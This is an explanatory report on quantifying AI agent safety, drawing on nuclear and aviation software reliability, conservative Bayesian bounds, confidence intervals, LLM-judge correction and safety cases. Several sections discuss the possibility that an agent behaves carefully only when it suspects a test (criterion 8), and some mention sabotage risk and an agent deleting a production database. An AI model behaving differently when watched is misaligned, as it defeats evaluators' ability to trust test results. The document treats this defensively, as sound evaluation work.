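Let *P* be the unknown probability that the system fails on a demand. An assessor is willing to state only one belief: with confidence 1 − *x*, *P* is at most *y*. The probability of failure on the next demand, taking the assessor's doubt into account, is the average of *P* over everything the assessor considers possible. To find the worst case, make this average as large as the stated belief allows:

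1. With probability 1 − *x*, *P* lies between 0 and *y*. The worst value in this range is *y*.
2. With probability *x*, *P* lies above *y*. The worst value is 1, a system that always fails.
3. The average is then (1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

With 99 percent confidence in a probability of 1 in 10,000, the doubt *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.0001. The worst case is 0.010099, or about 1 in 99, and almost all of it comes from the 1 percent doubt.

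To justify a figure of 1 in 1,000 from a belief about 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs

*x* + 0.0001 − 0.0001*x* ≤ 0.001,

which gives *x* ≤ 0.0009 / 0.9999, or about 0.00090. The required confidence is therefore about 99.91 percent. A stronger belief about *P* hardly helps. Even if *y* were zero, so that the assessor believed the system never failed, the required confidence would still be 99.9 percent.

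#### What testing changes

Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too conservative to be useful by itself. It improves quickly once the system has handled some demands without failing, because a system that always fails would have failed the first one. The worst case is then a system that fails often enough to matter but rarely enough to have had a reasonable chance of passing. After 50 demands without a failure, that worst-case system has a failure probability of about 1 in 50.

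The table shows the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand for assessors who started with different degrees of confidence that *P* was at most 0.0005.

| Demands without failure | 90% confident | 95% confident | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 |

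The figures approach 0.0005 but never fall below it, however long the system runs without failing. The assessor never said how likely the smaller values were, so the method places all of that probability at 0.0005. This limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability that the system has no faults. With 99 percent confidence in a bound of 0.0005, including a 50 percent chance that the system is faultless, the worst case after 1,000 demands is 0.000189. A formal proof might support such a belief for a simple system.

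These results assume that the tests represent real use and that the tester recognises every failure. Suppose that, before the 300 runs, the company is 95 percent confident that at most 1 task in 1,000 would lead to a destructive command. The worst-case probability of a destructive command on the next task is then about 5.1 percent. After 300 clean runs it falls to about 0.11 percent, if the script misses nothing and criteria 7 and 8 hold. But if the company is still only 90 percent confident in those conditions and assumes the worst when they fail, the probability is more than 10 percent despite the clean runs.

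#### Later versions

The method is now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs and then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with them gives the claim the least support (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

The least favourable distribution must suit the question. Bishop and colleagues warn against using the bound for one demand to calculate the chance of surviving many. With 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 demands, the bound for one demand is 0.010099. Treating that as a fixed failure rate would give about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000 demands, but the correct worst case is 0.99 × 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. The 1 percent doubt is about whether the system is bad at all, so it should count once, not at every demand.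 Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities of future operation without failure.

### When a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

AI developers have used a similar rule for dangerous capabilities. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, which included filters against help with certain weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

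Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability in earlier models. It said it could not do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had the capability. In one trial, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, so it was not assuming the worst about everything.

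OpenAI made a comparable decision in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. It lacked definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. It gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity.

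Anthropic has also tried to avoid deciding exactly when a model crosses a threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it expected that later models might approach its threshold for automating AI research. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report, which the threshold would require, for every later model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

#### Why caution raises one rating and lowers another

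Preparing for the worse possibility can mean giving a higher or a lower rating, depending on what is being rated. If nobody can rule out that a model could help with a biological weapon, a cautious developer rates its capability high and adds safeguards. The same developer rates an agent's safety low and restricts its use if nobody can show that it is careful outside tests.

A reader who sees "High capability" may conclude that tests demonstrated the capability, and a reader comparing two models may mistake a lack of evidence about one for greater skill. The wording "Treated as High because tests could not rule it out" avoids both mistakes. A report that combines capability and safety ratings in one table should also state whether a higher or lower rating is worse for each.

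"Could not rule out" also needs a limit, since nobody can rule out anything completely. If mere possibility were enough, every model would need the strongest safeguards. The decision should weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the drawbacks of the safeguards, including refusals of legitimate requests from biologists. Anthropic had test results that made the capability harder to dismiss than before, which is a better reason for caution than a lack of proof that the capability is absent. A clearer rule would also state in advance which results count as ruling out a capability.

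### Objections to caps

**Caps discard information.** An agent with nine passes and one unchecked criterion can get the same grade as an agent with one pass and nine unchecked criteria. This matters if someone uses the capped figure for another purpose. For example, when calculating a nuclear plant's total risk, a very pessimistic figure for software could make the software look like the main danger and distract from a worse one. ONR therefore distinguishes the high-confidence figures that support a claim from the best estimates that usually go into such calculations, and may accept a best estimate better than 1 in 10,000. A separate research report for ONR recommends modelling digital systems in more detail to reduce conservatism. The company can likewise cap the verdict and publish every result beside it.

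**The ceiling is arbitrary.** The limit of 1 in 10,000 for software doesn't follow from probability theory. Lundteigen and Rausand ask what the limits in IEC 61508 are based on and whether such rules might give false comfort, though they conclude that the limits seem useful for preserving good practice.

The nuclear ceiling has some practical basis. At one test a minute, 46,000 tests take about 32 days, while the 460,000 needed to support a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take most of a year. This explains the rough size of the limit but not its exact value. Stronger claims also warrant some distrust, even when the calculations support them. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and that human wickedness is not the cause. A somewhat arbitrary limit set in advance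 can be better than a precise one that a developer negotiates after seeing the results. But whoever sets it should call it a policy choice so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

**Different systems get the same grade.** Suppose nobody has examined criterion 8 for one agent, while researchers have spent months looking for differences in another agent's behaviour and found none. The criterion remains unsettled for both, so a simple cap treats them alike. The nuclear limits for classes 2 and 3 suggest a solution, because they let operators with better evidence make a stronger claim, up to the class's limit. The company could rate both agents "safe under supervision" but require approval of every command from the first and only of commands that delete or publish something from the second.

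**The cap may never be lifted.** No program can show that the list of harms is complete, so a rule that required a machine check of criterion 9 would keep every agent supervised forever. That may be the right policy, but the company should then admit that no agent can earn its top grade. Otherwise it should state what evidence would be enough to lift the cap, including human judgment. Without that statement, developers have little reason to collect better evidence. Caps can also change. IEC 61508 gained its second route in 2010, and Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust the stronger safeguards if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

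### A grade for the agent case

To apply a cap, the company first has to define what each grade permits.

| Grade | Permitted use |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | None |
| Safe under supervision | The agent works on a copy of the repository, with no network access and no keys to other systems. A person approves each command before it runs and reviews the changes before merging them. |
| Safe unattended | The agent works directly in the repository, and staff respond to alarms. |

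"Safe unattended" would be unjustified if any of the four unchecked criteria were not met. It is harder to say whether "safe under supervision" could still be true if none of them were met.

Even if the 300 tasks are unrepresentative, or the agent is careful only during tests, the reviewer still sees each command before it runs. Slow responses to alarms matter much less because the agent waits for approval. An unlisted harm is harder to deal with because a reviewer may not recognise it, which is why the copy is restricted. An agent without network access could not have made the call that deleted PocketOS's database, even if the password scan had missed the key.

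The middle grade can therefore hold even if all four criteria fail, so the company should cap the verdict there. The agent earns that grade only if the company also confirms that no command can run without approval and that the copy has no connection to other systems. Programs can check both conditions, and the grade below assumes that they pass.

The grade still relies on the reviewers, who may stop reading carefully after approving hundreds of harmless commands. If they approve a destructive one, the company loses a copy it can replace. If they merge harmful code, the damage could be greater, although the company faces a similar risk with code written by people. "Acceptably safe under supervision" is therefore a reasonable judgment, provided the report states that no check has established that the reviewers read carefully.

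The company can also publish what would lift each cap:

| Unchecked criterion | What would lift the cap |
|---|---|
| 7. The tasks resemble the real work | A named engineer finds no important difference between the tasks and a fresh random sample of real work, and repeats the comparison when the work changes. |
| 8. The agent behaves the same when it does not suspect a test | Tests give good evidence that the agent cannot tell the sampled tasks from real ones, and its conduct in both is similar. |
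| 9. The list of harms is complete | An outside team searches for a set time without finding a new serious harm, and the company limits the agent's access so that it can reverse the damage from a harm nobody listed. |
| 10. Staff will act on alarms in time | Staff respond in time in repeated unannounced drills, or the company installs an automatic stop that makes their response unnecessary. |

Some of this evidence depends on human judgment, so it will leave a criterion unchecked. The report should state that the company is choosing to accept that judgment in place of a machine check.

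Until then, the verdict could read: "Safe under supervision. Six criteria passed machine checks, none failed, and four are unchecked. Each of the four prevents a higher grade." If the company installed an automatic stop, it would remove one reason for the cap, but the grade would stay the same until it dealt with the other three.

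## What does a confidence interval cover, and what does it leave out?

The grade "safe under supervision" doesn't show how often the agent might do damage, but the company can estimate this from criterion 5, for which a script found no destructive command in 300 sampled tasks. A confidence interval converts this result into a range for the rate of destructive commands on further tasks of the same kind. The range accounts for the chance that 300 other tasks would have gone differently, but not for the possibility that the company sampled the wrong kind of task.

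### No failures in 300 runs

Let *p* be the probability that the script finds a destructive command in a task. If the tasks are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

1. Set (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05.
2. Take the 300th root: 1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.9901.
3. So *p* is about 0.0099, or 0.99 percent.

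Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound after *n* clean runs at about 3/*n*, or about 1 percent for 300 runs. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

At a rate of 0.99 percent, the agent would run a destructive command in about 99 of every 10,000 tasks. If it handles 10,000 tasks a year, the company can't rule out an average of about two such tasks a week.

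The 95 percent is how often the method gives a bound at or above the true rate, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 0.99 percent. Much lower rates would also fit the result. An agent with a rate of 0.5 percent would produce 300 clean runs 22 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1 percent would do so 74 percent of the time.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to real work only if criteria 7 and 8 hold. Suppose 5 percent of the real work is database changes, and the 300 tasks included none. The agent could run a destructive command during every database change and still have run none in the 300 tasks. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0099, or about 5.9 percent, which is six times the calculated bound.

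If criterion 8 fails, the sample gives no bound on the agent's behaviour in ordinary work. If the script detects only 80 percent of the tasks that contain a destructive command, the bound on the true rate of such tasks rises from 0.99 to 1.24 percent.

Engineers knew about these conditions long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that tests predict a program's reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use, and that reliability always refers to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

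### Testing for very low failure rates

A stricter claim requires proportionally more clean runs. The table is based on 95 percent confidence, no failures, and consecutive ten-minute runs.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 57 years |

A single failure makes the test longer, because the company would then need 473 runs in total to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

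Aviation has much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

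Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Engineers sometimes fit a curve to the falling failure rate as they remove bugs, and use it to predict the reliability of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli applied such a curve to an experimental program from which researchers had removed six bugs. The curve predicted that reaching the aviation target would require removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

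The exception is a system that rarely has to act and is quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli exclude such systems because these are not usually real-time.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If an observer started with no knowledge of its failure rate, they calculate the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when the second period is as long as the first. Similarly, if the company starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, 300 clean runs give only about a 50 percent chance that the next 300 will also be clean.

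Standards bodies have handled this difficulty differently. Littlewood and Strigini quote an aviation standard that sets no numerical requirement for software errors, because the available methods could not establish one with enough confidence. They object that the standard relies on good practice and documentation, which fall far short of showing that the software is reliable enough. IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validation at SIL 4, its strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of IEC 61508 acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

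Computing has since become much cheaper. The company could run 100 copies of its agent at once and complete 3 million runs in about seven months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more tests than in 1993, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the results is right. For the agent, 3 million clean runs would remove almost all the doubt due to sampling but none of the doubt about criteria 7 and 8. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system proposed for a new British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail on no more than 1 in a billion demands, 100 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B.

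### Error bars for AI evaluations

AI evaluators have been slow to report uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. Much recent work builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), in which a researcher at Anthropic proposes treating an evaluation as an experiment whose questions are drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population.

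The standard error is the typical distance between a score and its true value. For a test with pass-or-fail questions, Miller calculates it as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of questions. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A model that passes 80 percent of 500 questions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its interval runs from 76.5 to 83.5 percent.

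This formula doesn't work for the agent. With no failures in 300 runs, *s* and the standard error are both zero, which would put the failure rate at exactly zero. Another common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the observed results and measures how much they vary. It also gives zero, because every new sample contains only runs without failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how often such errors matter by simulating evaluations whose true scores they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated belief about the rate and updates it with the results. These methods give sensible answers for the agent, as does the exact Clopper–Pearson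 method:

| Method | 95% interval for 0 failures in 300 |
|---|---|
| Usual formula or bootstrap | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0% to 1.22% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.01% to 1.22% |
| Exact upper bound only | 0% to 0.99% |

The upper limit in the last row is lower because the one-sided method puts the whole 5 percent chance of error at the top of the range, while the two-sided methods split it between the two ends. Either approach is reasonable for a safety report, as long as the company chooses it before seeing the results and states which one it chose.

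#### Related tasks

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Many tests have several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller adjusts the standard error for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was about three times the unadjusted one.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how unreliable an interval can be without this adjustment. A model answered grade-school mathematics problems generated by filling templates with different names and numbers. When a test took one problem from each of 100 templates, its score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When it took ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual 95 percent intervals were equally wide for both tests,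 and for the second they contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

The more similar the results within a cluster are, the less information the sample gives. If each cluster has *m* tasks and the correlation between results in the same cluster is *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the company's 300 tasks are 30 variants each of ten original tasks, with *ρ* = 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 3.9, so the sample gives about as much information as 77 independent tasks, and the upper bound rises from 0.99 percent to about 3.8 percent. If all variants of a task always gave the same result, the sample would give as much information as ten tasks, and the bound would be 26 percent.

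The company cannot calculate *ρ* from its own sample because 300 identical results show no differences between clusters. Qiu instead estimates *ρ* from earlier results on other problems and widens the interval accordingly. For the mathematics problems, this raised coverage to 93–98 percent when the tests used few templates. Coverage fell as low as 76 percent for estimates of the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts.

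#### Which population?

A confidence interval needs to be reported with the quantity it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The interval for the larger population is wider because it also accounts for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even though the evidence does not show a difference across similar questions.

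For the agent, the narrower target is how often it would run a destructive command if the company repeated the same 300 tasks, and the wider target is how often it would do so on new tasks chosen in the same way. The company wants to know how often it would do so in next year's work, but no formula connects the sample to that work unless the company assumes criterion 7 is met.

### Correcting a model judge

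A script that searches for commands cannot recognise every harmful action, so the company might use a model judge instead. Suppose the judge flags 8 percent of 1,000 new runs as harmful. It flags 80 percent of harmful runs (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of harmless runs unflagged (its specificity).

Let *θ* be the true share of harmful runs. The judge correctly flags 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest:

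0.08 = 0.80*θ* + 0.05(1 − *θ*) = 0.05 + 0.75*θ*

This gives *θ* = 0.03/0.75, or 4 percent. In 1,000 runs, 40 would be harmful and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also flag 48 of the 960 harmless runs, making 80 flags in total. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, so the interval has to allow for errors in them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add up the uncertainty from three samples. If *p* is the flagged share among *n* runs, and people have labelled *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless runs to measure the sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity *q*₀, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

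[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Suppose the engineers measured the judge's errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless runs. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95 percent interval for the harmful share runs from 0 to 9.2 percent. An interval calculated from the flags alone, 6.3 to 9.7 percent, would look more precise but would exclude the corrected estimate of 4 percent.

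Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the specificity, because harmless runs are so much more common that even a small share of false alarms adds many flags. If the engineers labelled 1,000 harmless runs and still found a specificity of 0.95, the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 7.1 percent. Lee and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how many runs of each kind to label.

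#### When the correction fails

Corrected intervals work much better than uncorrected ones if the judge's error rates are estimated accurately. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared methods for estimating how often people prefer one chatbot to another. When the judge was strongly biased, the uncorrected 90 percent intervals never contained the true rate, while several corrected ones contained it about as often as they should. One of these methods, prediction-powered inference, takes the average of a small set of human grades and adjusts it based on how the judge's average grade on those examples differs from its average on the full test.

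The correction can fail when evaluators measure a judge's errors on one model and apply them to another. Lee and colleagues' correction stays valid when the share of harmful runs changes, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler (2026) tested this condition in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Fiedler scored each judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge scored 0.38 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate confidently ranked the less accurate model higher.

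A small change in the judge's specificity would be enough to mislead the company. Suppose the company measured a specificity of 0.95 on an older agent, but the judge's specificity on the new agent is 0.92. Then the 8 percent of runs the judge flagged are all false alarms, and the corrected rate is zero, not 4 percent. The company therefore has to label some of the new agent's runs.

A judge's scores need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. Arawjo also describes a real judge that was in "substantial agreement" with people, but its raw scores would have led a researcher to publish a false result.

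Rare harms are particularly hard to measure this way. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge would flag 5 percent of runs if none were harmful and 5.08 percent if 1 in 1,000 were. The company would need more than 300,000 runs to tell these two rates apart reliably, even if it knew the judge's error rates exactly. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops a method for certifying models with imperfect judges, warns that its approximations may be less precise for rare failures. Having people read every flagged run would be more practical, because it removes the false alarms and leaves the company with only the judge's misses to correct for.

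A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should wrongly flag about 15 of 300 harmless runs. If it flags none, its measured error rates probably don't apply to these runs.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are right. *Noisy but Valid* notes that people often disagree about safety questions, so there may be no agreed label to measure the judge against.

### Runs without a grade

Some runs may have no grade because the log is missing or the judge cannot decide. Suppose the company can grade 900 of its 1,000 runs, and 9 of those 900 are failures. If none of the 100 ungraded runs failed, the rate in the sample is 9 in 1,000, or 0.9 percent. If all of them failed, it is 109 in 1,000, or 10.9 percent. Dropping the ungraded runs gives 9 in 900, or 1.0 percent, which is close to the bottom of the possible range.

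The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of bound for surveys and other studies with missing data. The overall failure rate is

(share graded × failure rate among graded runs) + (share ungraded × failure rate among ungraded runs).

The company knows everything in this formula except the last rate, which must lie between 0 and 100 percent. The range is therefore as wide as the share of runs without a grade, here 10 percentage points. A confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows, but this range would be just as wide with a million runs if 10 percent still had no grade.

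The company can narrow the range by making assumptions, and Manski's approach shows how much each one contributes:

| Assumption about the ungraded runs | Failure rate in the sample |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% to 10.9% |
| They fail at least as often as graded runs | 1.0% to 10.9% |
| They fail at most five times as often | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| They fail equally often | 1.0% |

Dropping the ungraded runs relies on the last assumption, which is doubtful for an agent. An agent that damages the project folder may also destroy its own log, so missing grades may be more common among failures. The company could test the assumption by recovering a random selection of the missing logs.

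These bounds describe only the 1,000 runs. To cover further tasks of the same kind, the company can take the lower end of the 95 percent interval for 9 failures and the upper end of the interval for 109 failures, for a range of about 0.5 to 13.0 percent. Most of that width comes from the missing grades. Analysis choices can also widen a range, as they did for an estimate METR published in November 2026.

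### Can an interval include doubt about an unchecked criterion?

A confidence interval in the strict sense cannot account for uncertainty about criterion 8, because its 95 percent refers to variation between samples and criterion 8 does not vary that way. If the agent is careful only under test, it will be careful in every sample the company draws, and each sample will produce the same misleading bound.

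Evaluators can sometimes turn such a doubt into a source of variation they can measure. OpenAI researchers measured how far tests can be from real use by comparing their forecasts with the rates of misbehaviour after release. A company with similar comparisons for many earlier agents could treat each agent as one draw and widen its interval to match the usual error. Qiu similarly uses earlier results to estimate the correlation within clusters.

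This works only if the new agent resembles the earlier ones, and a company rarely has many earlier agents to compare it with. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the same problem for development methods. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, they put the chance of success in the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 90 percent after eight successes.

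#### A probability for the criterion

The Bayesian answer is to state a probability that the criterion holds. Littlewood and Strigini recommend doing this for the assumptions behind a reliability claim. At a minimum, they write, an assessor can assume that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. (The conservative Bayesian bounds used for nuclear software apply the same caution to beliefs about the failure rate.)

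Suppose the company wants to know the probability that its agent runs a destructive command in at most 1 percent of tasks. It treats all rates as equally likely before the tests, and counts the claim as false whenever criterion 7 or 8 fails. The probability is then its confidence that both criteria hold, multiplied by the probability that the rate is low enough if they do:

| Confidence that criteria 7 and 8 hold | After 300 clean runs | After 3,000 clean runs |
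|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% |

More testing cannot raise the result above the figure in the left column, because the runs give no evidence that the criteria hold. A clean record can count slightly against criterion 8. Suppose the company was 90 percent confident in criterion 8 before the tests. An agent that behaves the same everywhere had an 80 percent chance of a clean record, while one that is careful only under test was certain to have one. After a clean record, the company's confidence should fall to 88 percent. The figures in the left column must therefore be the company's confidence after it has seen the results.

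#### The objection

The difficulty is that the 90 percent is an opinion. One engineer might be 99 percent confident in criteria 7 and 8 and another 50 percent. From the same 300 runs, they would report probabilities of 94 and 48 percent. These figures differ only because the engineers' opinions differ, but a reader who sees only "94 percent" would probably take it for a measurement. To avoid this problem, Bowyer and colleagues treat all scores as equally likely beforehand, so that the results alone determine the interval. They note that a more specific starting belief can be arbitrary and bias the result.

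Starting beliefs matter most when the evidence is weak compared with the claim. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already have put that chance at about 46 percent, so the test raised it by only about four points.

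Littlewood and Strigini describe engineers they respect who reject such probabilities altogether, as a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. The two reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that probabilities let people compare doubts from different sources and argue about them openly. They also think the calculation is useful when it shows only limited grounds for confidence.

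Letting the agent work unattended implies some level of confidence in criteria 7 and 8, even if the company doesn't state a number. But a combined figure hides how much of it is judgment. The company can report the bound of 0.99 percent with its conditions, and state separately who estimated the probability of those conditions and on what grounds.

The company can also calculate the level of confidence at which the decision would change. If it requires at least 90 percent confidence that the rate is no more than 1 percent, after 300 clean runs it must be about 94.6 percent confident that criteria 7 and 8 hold. A reader can compare that threshold with the evidence for the two criteria without accepting anyone else's estimate. If the company's engineers cannot agree on whether their confidence meets the threshold, the company should report the disagreement rather than average their estimates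 into a single probability.

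## How does a safety case list the doubts that remain?

If the company's engineers disagree about criterion 8, a reader will want to know exactly what they doubt and what would follow if the doubt were right. A safety case lets its authors mark each claim they have not supported and lets reviewers attach objections to individual steps.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims in a safety case are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, such as test results. Arguments explain why a claim follows from the evidence, or from smaller claims beneath it. The authors start with the conclusion and divide it until every branch ends in evidence or in something they ask the reader to accept without it. For the agent case, the result might look like this:

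```
Claim: The agent is acceptably safe to work unattended in this repository.
  Argument: Safety requires ten criteria, and all ten hold.
    Claims 1 to 6    Evidence: results of the six checks
    Claims 7, 8, 10  Undeveloped
    Claim 9          Assumption
```

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used format, rectangles represent claims and circles represent evidence. A small hollow diamond under a claim marks it as undeveloped, meaning not yet supported. An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which the authors ask the reader to accept. A diamond suits criterion 7, because an engineer could supply the missing support by comparing the tasks with real work. Criterion 9 is better marked as an assumption, because a diamond would wrongly suggest that the company will one day prove its list of harms complete.

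*MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, contains a worked example whose top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. One of the two claims beneath it, that the aircraft is safe to operate, carries a note that the example does not develop it further. Lower down, the claim that the flying orders reduce the hazards rests on a labelled assumption that the list of credible hazards is complete. The manual adds that another part of the safety case would have to justify this assumption. Criterion 9 in the agent case has the same gap.

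The manual also shows how authors can reword a claim they could never support. "All aircrew are qualified" would be false in any unit that trains new crew. The manual recommends claiming instead that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction by qualified instructors, which is true and can be supported with training records.

### Assurance 2.0

The symbols show where support is missing, but not whether the conclusion holds without it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a stricter method that addresses this. In Assurance 2.0, a branch may end only in evidence, an assumption, a reference to a separate safety case, or a residual doubt, meaning an objection that the safety case's writers have knowingly accepted.

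#### Finding the missing claims

Every step of the argument must be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the upper claim must also be true. If the lower claims only "strongly suggest" the upper one, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the step is wrong or incomplete.

This rule exposes residual claims that a looser argument could leave unstated. Suppose the company argues that its agent rarely runs destructive commands because a script found none in 300 tasks. This step is not deductive, since the tasks might not be typical or the agent might behave differently outside tests. To make it deductive, the company has to add criteria 7 and 8 as separate claims.

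Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence measured from the more useful claim it is meant to support. Their example is American aircraft in the Second World War. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald concluded that the engines needed the armour, rather than the fuselage, because planes with heavy engine damage had not come back and so were missing from the figures.

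A side-claim states the conditions under which a step is valid. If the authors divide safety into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have identified all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting it with evidence that people diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence would strengthen the case that criterion 9 is met but would not settle it.

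#### Indefeasibility

The whole argument must be indefeasible, which means the authors have considered and answered credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. Doubts can remain, but the authors must identify them and be confident that the decision would survive them. They can stop working on the case once they meet this standard.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the standard very demanding. They developed it mainly for traditional systems such as flight controls, where they expect near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody understands a large language model that well, so a safety case for an AI agent will usually either fall short of the standard or rely more on safeguards around the agent, such as restricted access and human approval.

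#### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is an objection that would undermine a step if it were true. Assurance 2.0 handles one as follows:

1. Someone who doubts a step attaches a note to it, even if the note only reads "something is wrong here".
2. The authors investigate, and either dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific claim.
3. They build an argument for or against that claim, which may itself attract defeaters.
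4. If the defeater turns out to be false, they keep it as a record for later reviewers. If it is true, they change the argument or the system, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt.

For criterion 8, a reviewer might object that the agent can recognise the 300 tasks as tests. The company might answer that it copied the tasks from real requests. The reviewer could object to that answer too, because the test environment had no network connection, which the agent could have noticed.

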